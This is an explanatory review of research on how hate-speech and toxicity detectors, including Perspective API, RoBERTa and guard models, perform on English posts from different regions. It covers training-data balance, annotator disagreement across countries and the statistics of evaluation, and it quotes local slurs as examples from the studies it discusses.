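Some of the rules for choosing between the three labels (direct, reporting and none) are debatable. A tweet that denies a stereotype, for example saying that most poor people aren't violent, counts as reporting because the researchers think such denials can reinforce the stereotype. A tweet counts as direct if it rejects migrants on the grounds that the country should help its own homeless people first.

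Two annotators labelled every tweet independently and agreed on 71 percent. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people assigning the three labels at random, in roughly DRAX's proportions, would agree about a third of the time. Corrected for chance, the annotators' agreement of 0.71 becomes (0.71 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) = 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators then settled their disagreements by discussion and dropped 13 tweets that lacked context. If they always chose one of the two original labels, the average annotator matched the final label about 85 percent of the time, which is a useful benchmark for the classifiers.

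The team trained the classifiers on the 1,230 tweets from the first two months and tested them on the 586 from the last month, which resembles using a detector on new posts. They averaged the F1-scores for the three labels, weighting each by its number of test tweets. The best model was RoBERTa, a fairly small language model already trained on general text, which the team fine-tuned (trained further) on DRAX. It scored 0.64 and labeled 64 percent of the test tweets correctly. Always guessing "reporting" would have been right on 39 percent.

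GPT-4o scored 0.63 with nine examples in its prompt. A system that uses so few examples hardly depends on where the DRAX tweets come from, so the regional experiment is relevant mainly to models trained on many labelled tweets.

Two ready-made toxicity detectors did badly at separating direct hostility from everything else. They classified 63 and 67 percent of tweets correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would have classified 70 percent correctly.

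### The regional experiment

Curto and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the training tweets from North America and "Other" and tested it on the same 586 tweets as before. They don't give the number of test tweets per region. The table gives estimates, which assume that the same proportion of each region's tweets fell in the test month, and uses them to convert each change in F1 into a rough number of tweets.

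| Region of the test tweets | F1, trained on all six groups | F1, trained on North America and Other | Change | Test tweets (estimate) | Change in tweets (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 0.68 | 0.57 | −0.11 | 74 | 8 |
| Africa | 0.63 | 0.56 | −0.07 | 86 | 6 |
| Other | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.06 | 122 | 7 |
| South Asia | 0.67 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 65 | 3 |
| Europe | 0.61 | 0.57 | −0.04 | 116 | 5 |
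| North America | 0.67 | 0.64 | −0.03 | 122 | 4 |
| All | 0.64 | 0.58 | −0.06 | 586 | 35 |

The model trained on all six groups did as well on South Asian tweets as on North American ones, and slightly better on tweets from Oceania. It did worst on tweets from Europe and the Other group. The raw collection had about seven times as many tweets from Europe as from Oceania, so a region's share of the raw data does not reliably predict how hard its tweets are to classify.

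### Fewer regions, but also fewer tweets

North America and Other supply 42 percent of DRAX, so the smaller training set had about 510 tweets instead of 1,230. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula that separates the two things that changed:

error for a group ≈ a × (examples from the group)^−p + b × (all examples)^−q + c

The first term shrinks as the training set gains examples from the group itself, and the second shrinks as it gains examples from anywhere. The constant c is the error that no amount of data removes. The formula assumes a minimum number of examples from every group, so it can't predict what happens when a group has none. It does show why the DRAX result is hard to interpret. Africa's own examples fell from about 180 to zero while the total fell from 1,230 to 510, whereas for North America only the total fell.

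North America and Other kept all their own training tweets, so they can serve as a rough control. Their scores fell by 4.5 points on average (a point is 0.01 of F1). The four excluded regions fell by about 6 points on average, allowing for their different numbers of test tweets. If losing 720 training tweets hurts all regions equally, being left out lowered the excluded regions' scores by only about 2 more points.

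Other research suggests that the size of the training set matters less. Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, trained hate-speech detectors on samples of different sizes in five languages. Models built for a single language scored 1 to 3 points lower with 500 examples than with 1,000. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024) tested a larger version of RoBERTa on four tasks and found that its performance gains began to level off above 500 examples.

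If the smaller training set lowered performance by only 2 or 3 points in DRAX as well, exclusion would account for 3 or 4 of the 6 points that the excluded regions lost. But then it would be hard to explain why North America and Other lost 4.5 points. DRAX, which has three labels, may need more training data than the hate-speech datasets, which had two.

The researchers' explanation does not easily account for the result for Other. Other was in both training sets, yet its score fell by 6 points, more than the scores for South Asia or Europe, which were in only one. Other may contain some tweets from the excluded regions, since the matching rules put users who typed only "Lagos" or "Sydney" there. If so, the experiment would understate the effect of leaving a region out entirely.

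### How much could be chance

With so few test tweets per region, chance can move the scores a long way. For a simple proportion such as accuracy, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the score and n the number of test tweets. For Oceania, with a score of 0.68 on 74 tweets, the margin is about 11 points either way. For North America, with 122 tweets, it is about 8.

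These margins are approximate, because F1 isn't a simple proportion, and they are probably a little too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the formula on simulated results in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 test questions, the formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. For F1-scores, they recommend a Bayesian method that starts from the counts of correct and incorrect classifications.

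The comparison between the two models is more precise than these margins suggest, because both classified the same tweets and a difficult tweet is usually difficult for both. It depends only on the tweets that one model got right and the other got wrong. Suppose there were 16 of these in Oceania, and the model with more training data was right on 12 and the other on 4, which gives the observed difference of about 8 tweets. If the two models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8 percent of the time. Oceania also had the largest drop of the six regions, and the largest of several noisy results is likely to be exaggerated.

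Curto and colleagues averaged three training runs for their main results, and all runs were within 1 or 2 percent of the average. This limits the noise from training but not the noise from the choice of test tweets, because every run used the same test tweets.

The overall drop of 6 points is too large to be chance, so the smaller training set almost certainly made the classifier worse. If the models differed in this way on a fifth of all the test tweets, the drop would have a margin of error of about 4 points. But on the same assumption, the extra loss of 2 points in the excluded regions has a margin of about 7 points, so the loss from leaving a region out could be zero or as much as 9 points.

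### Direct hostility in Africa and Oceania

The researchers also point to the scores for direct hostility, the label they care about most. After training on North America and Other, the model scored 0.52 for Africa and 0.53 for Oceania, compared with 0.65 for North America and 0.66 for Other. They don't report these scores for a model trained on the full training set, so the gap may have existed before they removed any tweets.

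Curto and colleagues found that lower precision explains most of the gap. Precision falls when direct hostility is rarer, and about 34 percent of the North American tweets in DRAX express it, compared with about 25 percent of those from Africa and Oceania. A detector with a precision and recall of 0.65 on the North American tweets would wrongly flag about 18 percent of the tweets that aren't direct. If it made errors at the same rates on the African tweets, its precision would drop to 0.55 and its F1-score to 0.59. The lower share of direct hostility in the African tweets could therefore explain nearly half of the gap between North America and Africa.

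The same calculation predicts a score of 0.53 for South Asia, where only 18 percent of tweets are direct. The actual score was 0.62, although the model had trained on no tweets from the region. South Asian English apparently didn't lower the score much, or the South Asian test tweets happened to be easy.

The smaller training set also had a different mix of labels. About 35 percent of the tweets from North America and Other are labeled direct, compared with 28 percent of the full training set. A model trained on more direct examples tends to predict that label more often, which produces more false positives in regions where direct hostility is rarer. Matching the full set's mix of labels might therefore raise the scores for Africa and Oceania without adding tweets from either region.

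### A size-matched control

The DRAX data is public, so anyone could run a better test without labelling new tweets. The control would be a training set of about 510 tweets, with 85 from each of the six groups and the same mix of labels and topics as the set from North America and Other. If the balanced set gave clearly better results for Africa and Oceania, the size of the training set couldn't be the reason. The test would also show how balancing affects results for North America, whose training tweets would fall from about 255 to 85.

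A single sample of 510 tweets might be unusually good or bad, so the researchers should repeat the test with many random samples. Röttger and colleagues used ten for each size. Another option is to label about 720 more tweets from North America and Other, so that both training sets have 1,230. This would cost more but would match the choice dataset creators face, which is how to spend a fixed labelling budget.

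The small size of the test set is a harder problem. Researchers would need about 630 test tweets from a region to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference there, if the models again differed on a fifth of them. The entire DRAX test set has 586 tweets. Cross-validation, in which every tweet takes a turn in the test set, would provide only 202 to 379 test tweets per region, and the models would no longer be trained on earlier tweets and tested on later ones.

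The balanced set is far from certain to produce the better classifier. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied one group's share from 0 to 100 percent. Their datasets included medical images and online comments labelled for toxicity. The model performed equally well on some groups whether or not it had trained on them. But in a set of skin images, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10 percent lower when the model had trained on none from that source.

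They attribute the difference to how the model represents the groups internally. If it represents hostile tweets from Nigeria and the United States in nearly the same way, it can learn to recognise those from one country using examples from the other, and more Nigerian examples add little. If it represents them differently, it needs examples from both. In their experiments, the more a model's representations of two groups differed, the more the groups' shares of the training data tended to matter.

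One could in principle measure this separation for the regions in DRAX before collecting more tweets. But the measurement compares tweets with the same label, and DRAX has only 36 direct tweets from South Asia. Alloula and colleagues warn that small samples make groups look further apart than they are.

Rolf and colleagues' formula implies that, when examples are equally informative for every group, the training mix with the lowest error across the whole population contains a larger share of examples from small groups than their share of the population. The first examples from a group help most, so an extra tweet helps more when a region has ten tweets than when it has a thousand. This supports including more African tweets than a random sample would contain, but not necessarily equal numbers from every region.

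### Why DRAX can't show how common hostility is

Curto and colleagues treat the regional differences in direct hostility as preliminary evidence that cultural contexts affect attitudes to the poor. But the percentages describe only the 15 chosen topics, not all tweets about the poor.

In hypothetical country A, half of all tweets about the poor fall into the 15 topics, compared with a tenth in hypothetical country B. In both countries, 30 percent of the tweets in these topics are hostile, as are 2 percent of other tweets about the poor. A sample drawn like DRAX would show 30 percent for both, but the true rates would be 16 percent in A and about 5 percent in B.

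The quotas also distort the rates within the chosen topics. If one in fifty Kenyan tweets about the poor concerned refugees and one in five American ones did, DRAX would still aim for equal numbers of these tweets from both regions. Weighting each topic by how common it is in a region could correct for this. But weighting cannot recover the other 127 topics or the tweets without a topic, because the annotators labelled none of them.

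Measuring regional rates would require labelling a random sample from each region. If about 3 percent of tweets were hostile, a margin of error of 1 percentage point would require about 1,100 tweets per region, or 6,700 for all six groups. This sample would be nearly four times the size of DRAX but would contain only about 200 hostile tweets, compared with 520 in DRAX, so it would be poor for training a classifier to recognise hostility.

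## A toxicity detector tested on English tweets from seven countries

Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, studied a finished commercial detector, Google's Perspective API, so unlike the DRAX researchers they could not choose the training data. They looked for words that the detector misjudged in tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, describe this as the initial study of cross-cultural bias in such detectors, and it is the only one covered in their survey's section on geography.

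Perspective is an online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores short texts from 0 to 1 for "toxicity", meaning language rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Toxicity is broader than hate speech, which attacks people for characteristics such as religion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the detector. Google and DeepMind also used it to remove text from their language models' training data, so its errors could spread to those models.

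### How the test worked

The 73 million tweets came from a random sample of about a tenth of all tweets in 2018 and 2019. The researchers don't explain how they assigned tweets to countries or whether they filtered them by language. Many of the words they found for Mexico are Spanish, so the Mexican results are only partly about English.

| Country | Tweets | Words found | A local example |
|---|---|---|---|
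| Mexico | 14.6 million | 665 | pendejo (idiot) |
| Philippines | 12.4 million | 575 | kadiri (disgusting) |
| Pakistan | 11.8 million | 616 | harami (bastard) |
| India | 11.6 million | 666 | presstitute (a corrupt journalist) |
| Nigeria | 10.9 million | 543 | mumu (fool) |
| Ghana | 9.3 million | 377 | kwasia (fool) |
| Jamaica | 2.9 million | 260 | eediat (idiot) |

A word had to pass two comparisons to get onto a country's list. First, it had to be more common in the country's tweets that Perspective scored as toxic than in its other tweets, after an adjustment that kept rare words from qualifying by chance. Second, it had to be unusually common in those toxic tweets compared with a pool of equal numbers of toxic tweets from all seven countries. Suppose a word appears 700 times in the pool. If it were equally common in every country's toxic tweets, each country would supply about 100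 of those uses. A common English swear word might be close to that even split and drop out, but a word with 400 of its 700 uses in Nigeria would stay on Nigeria's list.

A word can pass both comparisons without being offensive. "Muslims" is on the Pakistani list, either because Perspective scores the word itself as toxic or because people often use it in tweets that are toxic for other reasons. To find out which, the researchers wrote 33 template sentences about a "person", which scored from 0.05 ("The person is there") to 0.89 ("Person sucks"). They replaced "person" with each noun or name on the lists and recorded how the 33 scores changed. A clustering program then sorted the words into four groups by how they changed the scores. The table shows the groups for India, under descriptive names.

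| Group | Effect on the template scores | Indian examples |
|---|---|---|
| Identity words | raise them, most of all in the middle of the range | muslim, hindu, women, feminist |
| Strong insults | raise nearly all of them to a high level | morons, imbecile, scumbag |
| Milder negative words | raise low scores but hardly change high ones | terrorist, thug, corrupt |
| Words with little effect | hardly change them | journalist, child, congi |

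An inoffensive word should not change the scores, so the identity group points to one kind of error. The last group contains another kind. "Journalist" and "child" belong there, but "congi" is a slur for supporters of India's Congress Party that Perspective apparently failed to detect.

### Harmless words flagged, local abuse passed

Perspective gave "You are a Tamilian!" a toxicity score of 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" a score of 0.17, although each sentence only says where someone comes from (a Tamilian is from the Tamil-speaking part of India). Many researchers counted a text as toxic from 0.7 upwards, a threshold that would flag only the first sentence. A prayer for suffering Muslims scored 0.67, but 0.36 when "people" replaced "muslims".

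The detector also misses local abuse. "Madarchod" is Hindi for "motherfucker", and Indians often use it in English tweets. "Madarchod, let it go!" scored 0.10, while the same sentence with the English word scored 0.97. A complaint about "presstitutes" scored 0.18, but the same complaint with "prostitutes in the press" scored 0.71.

Moving the threshold can't correct both errors. Lowering it enough to catch the Hindi insult would also flag "You are a Californian!", and raising it enough to avoid flagging the sentence about being Tamilian would let more abuse through. A moderation system that relied on these scores could remove a harmless post about being Tamil and leave up abusive replies to it.

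I would not read too much into the Tamilian example by itself. "You are a ...!" is often an insult, so an unfamiliar word might score high there whatever it means. Scoring an invented word in the same sentence would show whether Perspective had learned an association with Tamils or just responds to rare words in that position. The identity group is stronger evidence because it includes familiar words such as "women" and covers 33 sentences.

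The method probably finds a smaller share of the insults Perspective misses than of the words it wrongly flags. A word gets onto the list only if it is common in tweets that Perspective already scores as toxic. An unrecognised insult can qualify if people often use it alongside English swear words, but one that appears mostly in otherwise polite tweets would never be included in the templates. The size of the groups therefore can't show which error is more common.

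### What local raters thought

Ghosh and colleagues checked the groups with 25 raters per country, except in Jamaica, where they could not recruit any. Each rater labeled 50 words from the lists and 10 control words as inoffensive, sometimes offensive, highly offensive or unknown. This gave five ratings for each of 250 words per country.

The researchers expected raters to find the identity words as harmless as the words with little effect, and the milder negative words more offensive than either. The ratings mostly matched these expectations. In India, the ratings of the identity words and the words with little effect did not differ significantly, which supports the claim that Perspective wrongly scored the identity words as toxic.

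Contrary to the prediction, Nigerian raters found the identity group more offensive than the words with little effect, and slightly more offensive than the milder negative words. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that people in a country can judge its words differently from outsiders. But the Nigerian identity group contained "junkie" and "maggot" as well as "feminist" and "africans". The first two are insults in most kinds of English, so the result may reflect how the program grouped the words more than Nigerian attitudes. The group with little effect was also mixed, with both "ladies" and "ashawo", a Nigerian word for a prostitute.

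Five ratings are also too few to establish what a word means in a country, and the raters saw each word outside any sentence. The researchers add that their Indian raters may over-represent the middle class, upper castes and states with technology hubs. These raters might not notice some caste insults or might not find them offensive.

### Attempts to correct the errors

Correcting a detector usually means retraining it. The team did not have Perspective's training data, although two of the four authors worked at Google Research, so they built a stand-in by fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small language model, on comments that Jigsaw had published for a competition. According to Jigsaw's *Research* page, the competition drew on about 2 million comments from the Civil Comments platform.

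The same procedure found 150 suspect words in the stand-in, all of which it had also found with Perspective. The researchers tried three corrections on 120 of them: deleting every training comment that contained one of the words, replacing the words with a placeholder, and training the model a little further on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments for each word.

One of their measures is the probability that a toxic comment without a given word scores higher than a harmless comment with it. A low value means the word makes harmless comments look toxic. The table gives the average for all 120 words and for two of the groups, followed by the model's overall F1-score.

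| Correction | All words | Identity words | Strong insults | F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Deleting the comments | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Replacing the words | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Balancing the examples | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Deletion and replacement made the problem worse for identity words and lowered the model's F1 by 7 to 10 points. Balancing did no harm but gained only one point for identity words. The clearest improvement was for harmless comments that contain strong insults, such as those quoting someone.

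The researchers suspect that DistilBERT learned the associations from the general text it was trained on before the labelled comments. That would explain why deleting labelled comments didn't remove the associations. Deletion also discarded the harmless comments about Muslims or feminists, which could have taught the model that these words are not insults. Both explanations fit the results, and the second implies that a detector needs more harmless examples of such words.

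The trials provide little evidence about whether the detector misses local abuse, because the researchers kept only words that appeared in at least ten toxic and ten harmless comments. This rule excludes any insult absent from the training data.

### What the errors say about training data

Perspective probably missed the insults because it was trained on too few Indian, Nigerian or Jamaican comments. A detector can't learn that "congi" is a slur if the word never appears in its training data. But nobody outside Jigsaw can count how often it appeared there. If it did appear, annotators who didn't know the word may have labelled the comments as harmless.

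The wrongly flagged identity words need a different explanation. In early tests, Jigsaw found that its detector scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, even though American comments do mention gay men. A detector makes this mistake when a word appears mostly in abusive comments during training. Adding more Indian tweets could make the mistake worse if most of the added tweets that mention Muslims were hostile. A geographically balanced corpus would help with local insults, but it would fix the errors on identity words only if it also contained enough ordinary, friendly uses of them.

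Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw never documented who labelled Perspective's training comments or what instructions they followed. Outsiders can therefore measure a disparity but can't tell whether it came from the texts, the annotators or the instructions.

The seven-country test also has no American or British comparison. The researchers left out the countries where nearly everyone speaks English because they wanted to study varieties unlike those Perspective had probably trained on. So the study shows that the detector makes mistakes with Indian words, but not that it makes more mistakes with them than with Scottish or Texan ones. A fair comparison would require running the same procedure on tweets from Glasgow and Houston, with people there rating the words.

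*IndRegBias* (2026) offers some evidence that local training data helps. It is a set of 25,000 comments, in English and in English mixed with Indian languages, that experts labelled for prejudice between Indian regions. Language models were weak at recognising this prejudice but improved substantially after fine-tuning on the comments. However, fine-tuning teaches a model the labelling scheme as well as the local references, so an equal number of American comments labelled under similar rules might have produced part of the gain.

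### How raters in different countries judge the same post

All these tests rely on people to decide which answers are right, but Lee and colleagues found that annotators in five countries often disagreed. Their dataset has 1,580 English posts, 980 of them from an existing, mostly American collection. The team gathered the other 600 from Reddit and YouTube, using local terms for often-targeted groups in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore and South Africa. Five people in each country labelled each post, and the majority decided that country's label.

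One of the posts uses a slur for Aboriginal Australians. Majorities in Australia, the United Kingdom and South Africa labelled it hateful, but majorities in the United States and Singapore did not. A team that hired only American annotators would have labelled the post as not hateful and trained a detector to accept it.

Labels from Australia and the United Kingdom matched most often, on 83.7 percent of posts, and those from Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0 percent. The average for all pairs of countries was 78.8 percent. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly drew two random groups of five from all the annotators of each post, regardless of country, and these groups agreed on about 81 percent of posts. Most of the disagreement between countries would therefore be found between any two small groups of people. Compared with the random groups, agreement was about two percentage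 points lower for the average pair of countries and seven points lower for Singapore and South Africa.

Even those seven points may not be entirely due to culture, because the Singaporean annotators came from a different crowdsourcing service than the others. People on that service may work more or less carefully, or read the instructions differently.

Average agreement between countries was 80.5 percent on the mostly American posts and 76.2 percent on those gathered elsewhere, which suggests that local knowledge matters more for local posts. When the researchers examined 400 disputed posts, the most common reason for disagreement was sarcasm, followed by annotators' personal views on divisive subjects.

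In a larger comparison, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate English comments from Jigsaw's datasets. Each comment had at least three raters from each of eight world regions. Raters in the Arab countries and Latin America found the comments most offensive on average, while those in Oceania and the East Asian region, which included China, found them least offensive. But differences between individuals explained 39.5 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9 percent for country and 0.7 percent for region. The researchers did not select comments for their local content, so these figures probably understate how much country affects ratings of posts full of Nigerian or Australian references.

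*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose "I do not understand this message" for about 6 percent of the comments, compared with 2 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. Nigerians and Ghanaians may have been less willing to admit confusion, since it seems unlikely that they understood the comments better than Americans did. If so, some of their labels are guesses. Dataset creators who recruit abroad should test comprehension instead of relying on people to report confusion.

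The 2023 paper also compares the ratings with Perspective's scores. The scores matched the ratings from Latin America and the Arab countries best, and those from Oceania and the East Asian region worst. One would expect the opposite if a detector simply reflected the views of the countries that write the most English posts. Davani and colleagues suggest that crowdsourcing services recruit many of their annotators in poorer countries, so a detector could be trained mainly on posts from rich countries and labels from poorer ones. This is plausible, but it can't be confirmed because Jigsaw's documentation is missing.

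Language models also showed national differences in late 2023. GPT-4's answers matched the American labels in the five-country dataset for 80.6 percent of posts and the Singaporean labels for 74.7 percent. The gap remained on posts where all five annotators from a country had agreed, with GPT-4 matching 95 percent of the American labels and 87 percent of the Singaporean ones. Asking GPT-4 whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" slightly lowered its agreement with the Singaporean labels, to 73.3 percent.

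### Newer systems and the end of Perspective

Nobody appears to have repeated the seven-country test with the moderation systems of 2025 and 2026. In the nearest equivalent, *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial services, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. The services still relied heavily on identity words such as "black". They wrongly flagged posts that argued against hate, and missed hate that contained no slur. These errors closely resemble the two found in 2021, but the audit doesn't divide the results by country. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

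Many developers now use guard models, which are language models trained to check text against a safety policy. According to *TWGuard* (2026), a study of moderation in Taiwan, researchers generally test multilingual guard models by language, not by place. A good score for English could hide a poor one for Nigerian English. Some guard models let the operator write the policy, which might help with local insults if the operator knows them. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues found that neither Perspective nor GPT-5.1, a general language model, could reliably identify hate speech in representative samples of tweets.

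Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February and does not help users move to another service.

The scores from 2021 may already be out of date, because Jigsaw retrained the detector without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which the number of prompts counted as toxic in a well-known set fell by 49 percent when researchers rescored it with a later version. Perspective may now flag "madarchod", or no longer flag "Tamilian". Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but these don't show how it would score a new sentence.

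A researcher who already has access to Perspective could still find out by putting each noun and name from the seven lists into the 33 templates. The lists contain about 3,700 words, of which 77 percent are nouns or names, so this would take about 94,000 queries, or 26 hours at Perspective's standard limit of one query per second.

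## Hate-speech detection tested on tweets from Nigeria, India and Kenya

The seven-country test found words that Perspective scored incorrectly, but it couldn't measure how much of a country's hate speech a detector finds. That requires a random sample of the country's tweets, labelled by people who know the country. Hate speech is so rare that the sample has to be very large, and most teams have avoided the expense. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) uses such a sample for Nigeria, and *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses separate samples for the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. A detector trained on American posts was almost useless in Nigeria, but detectors also did badly on American tweets.

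### Two sets of random tweets

The NaijaHate team collected 2.2 billion tweets from 2.8 million users whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria, so the collection misses people who left that field empty. They found these users by following mentions from one Nigerian user to the next until no new ones turned up. Four Nigerians (a Hausa man, a Hausa-Fulani woman, an Igbo man and a Yoruba woman) labelled 30,000 random tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, with three of them reading each tweet. "Offensive" here means an insult that doesn't target a group such as an ethnicity or religion. Only 49 tweets, or 0.16 percent, were hateful, and offensive tweets were ten times as common.

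The HateDay tweets come from the 24-hour collection of September 2022 used earlier as a measure of Twitter's users. The researchers used Google's geocoder to match profile locations to countries, then drew 20,000 random tweets from each country, excluding retweets. Three people labelled each country's sample. The annotators for India, Nigeria and Kenya were citizens of those countries, and those for the United States were two Americans and a German who had lived there for over five years. There is no language filter in the published description of these samples, so the Indian one probably contains some Hindi.

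### Average precision and enriched test sets

Most detectors give each tweet a score instead of a yes or no. To evaluate the scores, researchers rank the tweets from highest to lowest. At each hateful tweet, they calculate the precision, which is the fraction of tweets up to and including that one that are hateful. The average precision is the mean of these values.

Suppose a detector ranks ten tweets from most to least likely to be hateful, and the three hateful ones come first, third and sixth. One harmless tweet ranks above the second hateful tweet, and three rank above the third. If the test set had 700 harmless tweets instead of seven, and the detector scored the extra ones much like the original seven, about 100 harmless tweets would rank above the second hateful tweet and about 300 above the third.

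| Hateful tweet | Rank among 10 tweets | Precision | Rank among 703 tweets | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Second | 3 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 102 | 2/102 = 0.02 |
| Third | 6 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 303 | 3/303 = 0.01 |
| Average precision | | 0.72 | | 0.34 |

The detector is the same in both cases, but its score falls by half. The ten-tweet set is enriched, meaning it has a much larger share of hateful posts than real traffic. Most academic datasets are enriched too, and about 31 percent of the posts in the English ones are hateful. Ranking tweets at random gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful tweets, so a score means little without knowing that share.

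The NaijaHate team measured the difference by testing the same models on the random sample and on an enriched set of 1,965 tweets that at least one of their models had scored highly. Half of the enriched set was hateful. All the models in the table were pretrained on a large amount of unlabelled text before learning from labelled posts. XLM-T was pretrained on tweets in many languages, BERTweet on English tweets, and NaijaXLM-T on text that included 198 million Nigerian tweets.

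| Model | Labelled training data | Enriched set | Random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | none | 50% | 0.16% |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 60.3% | 3.1% |
| Perspective | Jigsaw's own | 60.2% | 4.3% |
| XLM-T | HateXplain (American) | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| XLM-T | HERDPhobia (Nigerian) | 68.9% | 3.3% |
| XLM-T | HSCodeMix (Nigerian) | 63.7% | 1.9% |
| XLM-T | NaijaHate | 84.5% | 22.5% |
| NaijaXLM-T | NaijaHate | 90.2% | 33.1% |
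| BERTweet | NaijaHate | 88.5% | 34.0% |

The model trained on American posts could hardly tell hateful from harmless Nigerian tweets in either set. Its average precision on the enriched set was 60 percent, only ten points better than chance.

Enriched sets also tend to contain unrepresentative hate speech. The team chose part of its training data by searching for slurs and the names of groups that Nigerians often attack. In the random sample, 94 percent of hateful tweets contained none of the search terms, compared with 7.5 percent of those found by keyword. A test set built from those keywords would leave out nearly all the hate speech that Nigerians post.

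### Scores in four countries

HateDay tested Perspective along with the most popular open-source detectors for each country and two small general language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. The last column of the table divides Perspective's score by the share of hateful tweets, which is roughly the score a random ranking would get.

| Country | Hateful tweets | Best open-source detector | Perspective | Llama 3.1 | Perspective relative to chance |
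|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5% | 9.8% | 12.3% | 4.9% | 25 times |
| India | 1.7% | 7.8% | 42.9% | 13.4% | 25 times |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 30.9% | 8.6% | 2.6% | 29 times |
| Kenya | 0.2% | none found | 9.1% | 1.5% | 46 times |

The differences between Perspective's scores for the United States, Nigeria and Kenya are within the margins of error of 3 to 7 points, and the Kenyan score is based on only 31 hateful tweets. HateDay therefore provides no good evidence that Perspective is worse at ranking Nigerian or Kenyan hate speech than American hate speech, even though Perspective makes mistakes with many local words.

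India's score is clearly higher than the others, but hate speech is also more than three times as common there as in the American sample. Relative to chance, Perspective did equally well in India and the United States. This adjustment is crude and favours countries where hate speech is rare, because even a perfect detector could be only 59 times better than chance in India but 500 times better in Kenya. Still, it shows that the raw scores can't be used to rank countries by how well a detector handles their English.

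### Unfamiliar targets

The low rate of hate speech explains much of the drop in scores from enriched to random test sets, and part of the gap between countries. But the rate is the same for every model tested on the same Nigerian tweets, so differences between their scores must come from what the models learned.

A detector may have seen few examples of hostility to the groups targeted in a particular country, such as the Fulani in Nigeria. In HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues compared the targets covered by existing datasets with the targets of the hate speech they found. The best detector scored higher where the two matched more closely, with a correlation of 0.76 across the eight languages and four countries studied. Its scores did not correlate significantly with the number of labelled posts available. In India, 41 percent of hate speech was religious, mostly against Muslims, and existing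 datasets cover religion fairly well. Hate speech in the United States was often political, a category those datasets neglect.

This evidence is suggestive, but it rests on only twelve data points, and the United States shares its datasets with English as a whole. India also has both a good match and a high rate of hate speech, so differences in how rare hate speech is could explain part of the correlation.

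NaijaHate gives no scores by target, so it doesn't show how well models detect hate speech against the Fulani. It does show that training data covering one local target isn't enough. A model trained on HERDPhobia, a set of Nigerian tweets labelled for hostility to Fulani herdsmen, did badly on NaijaHate's random sample, which also contains attacks on women and on other ethnic groups.

### Pidgin and mixed languages

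Nigerian Pidgin is an English-based creole, and a detector trained on standard English may misread it. Annotators sorted 500 random Nigerian tweets by language and found that 77 percent were in English, 7 percent in Pidgin and 1.5 percent in a mixture of the two. Pidgin alone could explain the low scores only if much of the hate speech were in Pidgin. Mixed-language tweets were more common in the training data, at about 17 percent, but the team had found some of them by searching for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Pidgin insults.

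The models' scores also suggest that Pidgin is a secondary problem. BERTweet, which was trained mainly on English tweets, was among the best models. A model pretrained further on Pidgin news scored 19.1 percent on the random sample, and the general model it was based on scored 22.1 percent. That difference could be chance, and news is also written differently from tweets. None of these figures measure how well the detectors do on tweets written in Pidgin, so people who write mostly in Pidgin could still get much worse results than other Nigerians.

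*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) includes about 10,600 labelled Pidgin tweets in a collection covering 15 African languages. The dataset reuses some NaijaHate tweets, with new labels. The paper reports that keywords can mislead even within Nigeria, since "aboki" means "friend" in the north but can be an insult in the south.

Many Indians mix English with Hindi written in Latin letters, a combination known as Hinglish. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the best model given no training examples labelled 54 of 100 Hinglish comments correctly, little better than tossing a coin. The model tended to misclassify comments that contained words such as "rape", whatever their meaning. The 2026 paper argues that poor tests hold the field back more than weak models do, so it introduces pairs of nearly identical sentences. Both sentences in a pair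 contain the same slur, but only one uses it against someone. A detector that looks only for the slur therefore gets one of the two wrong.

### What local training data gained

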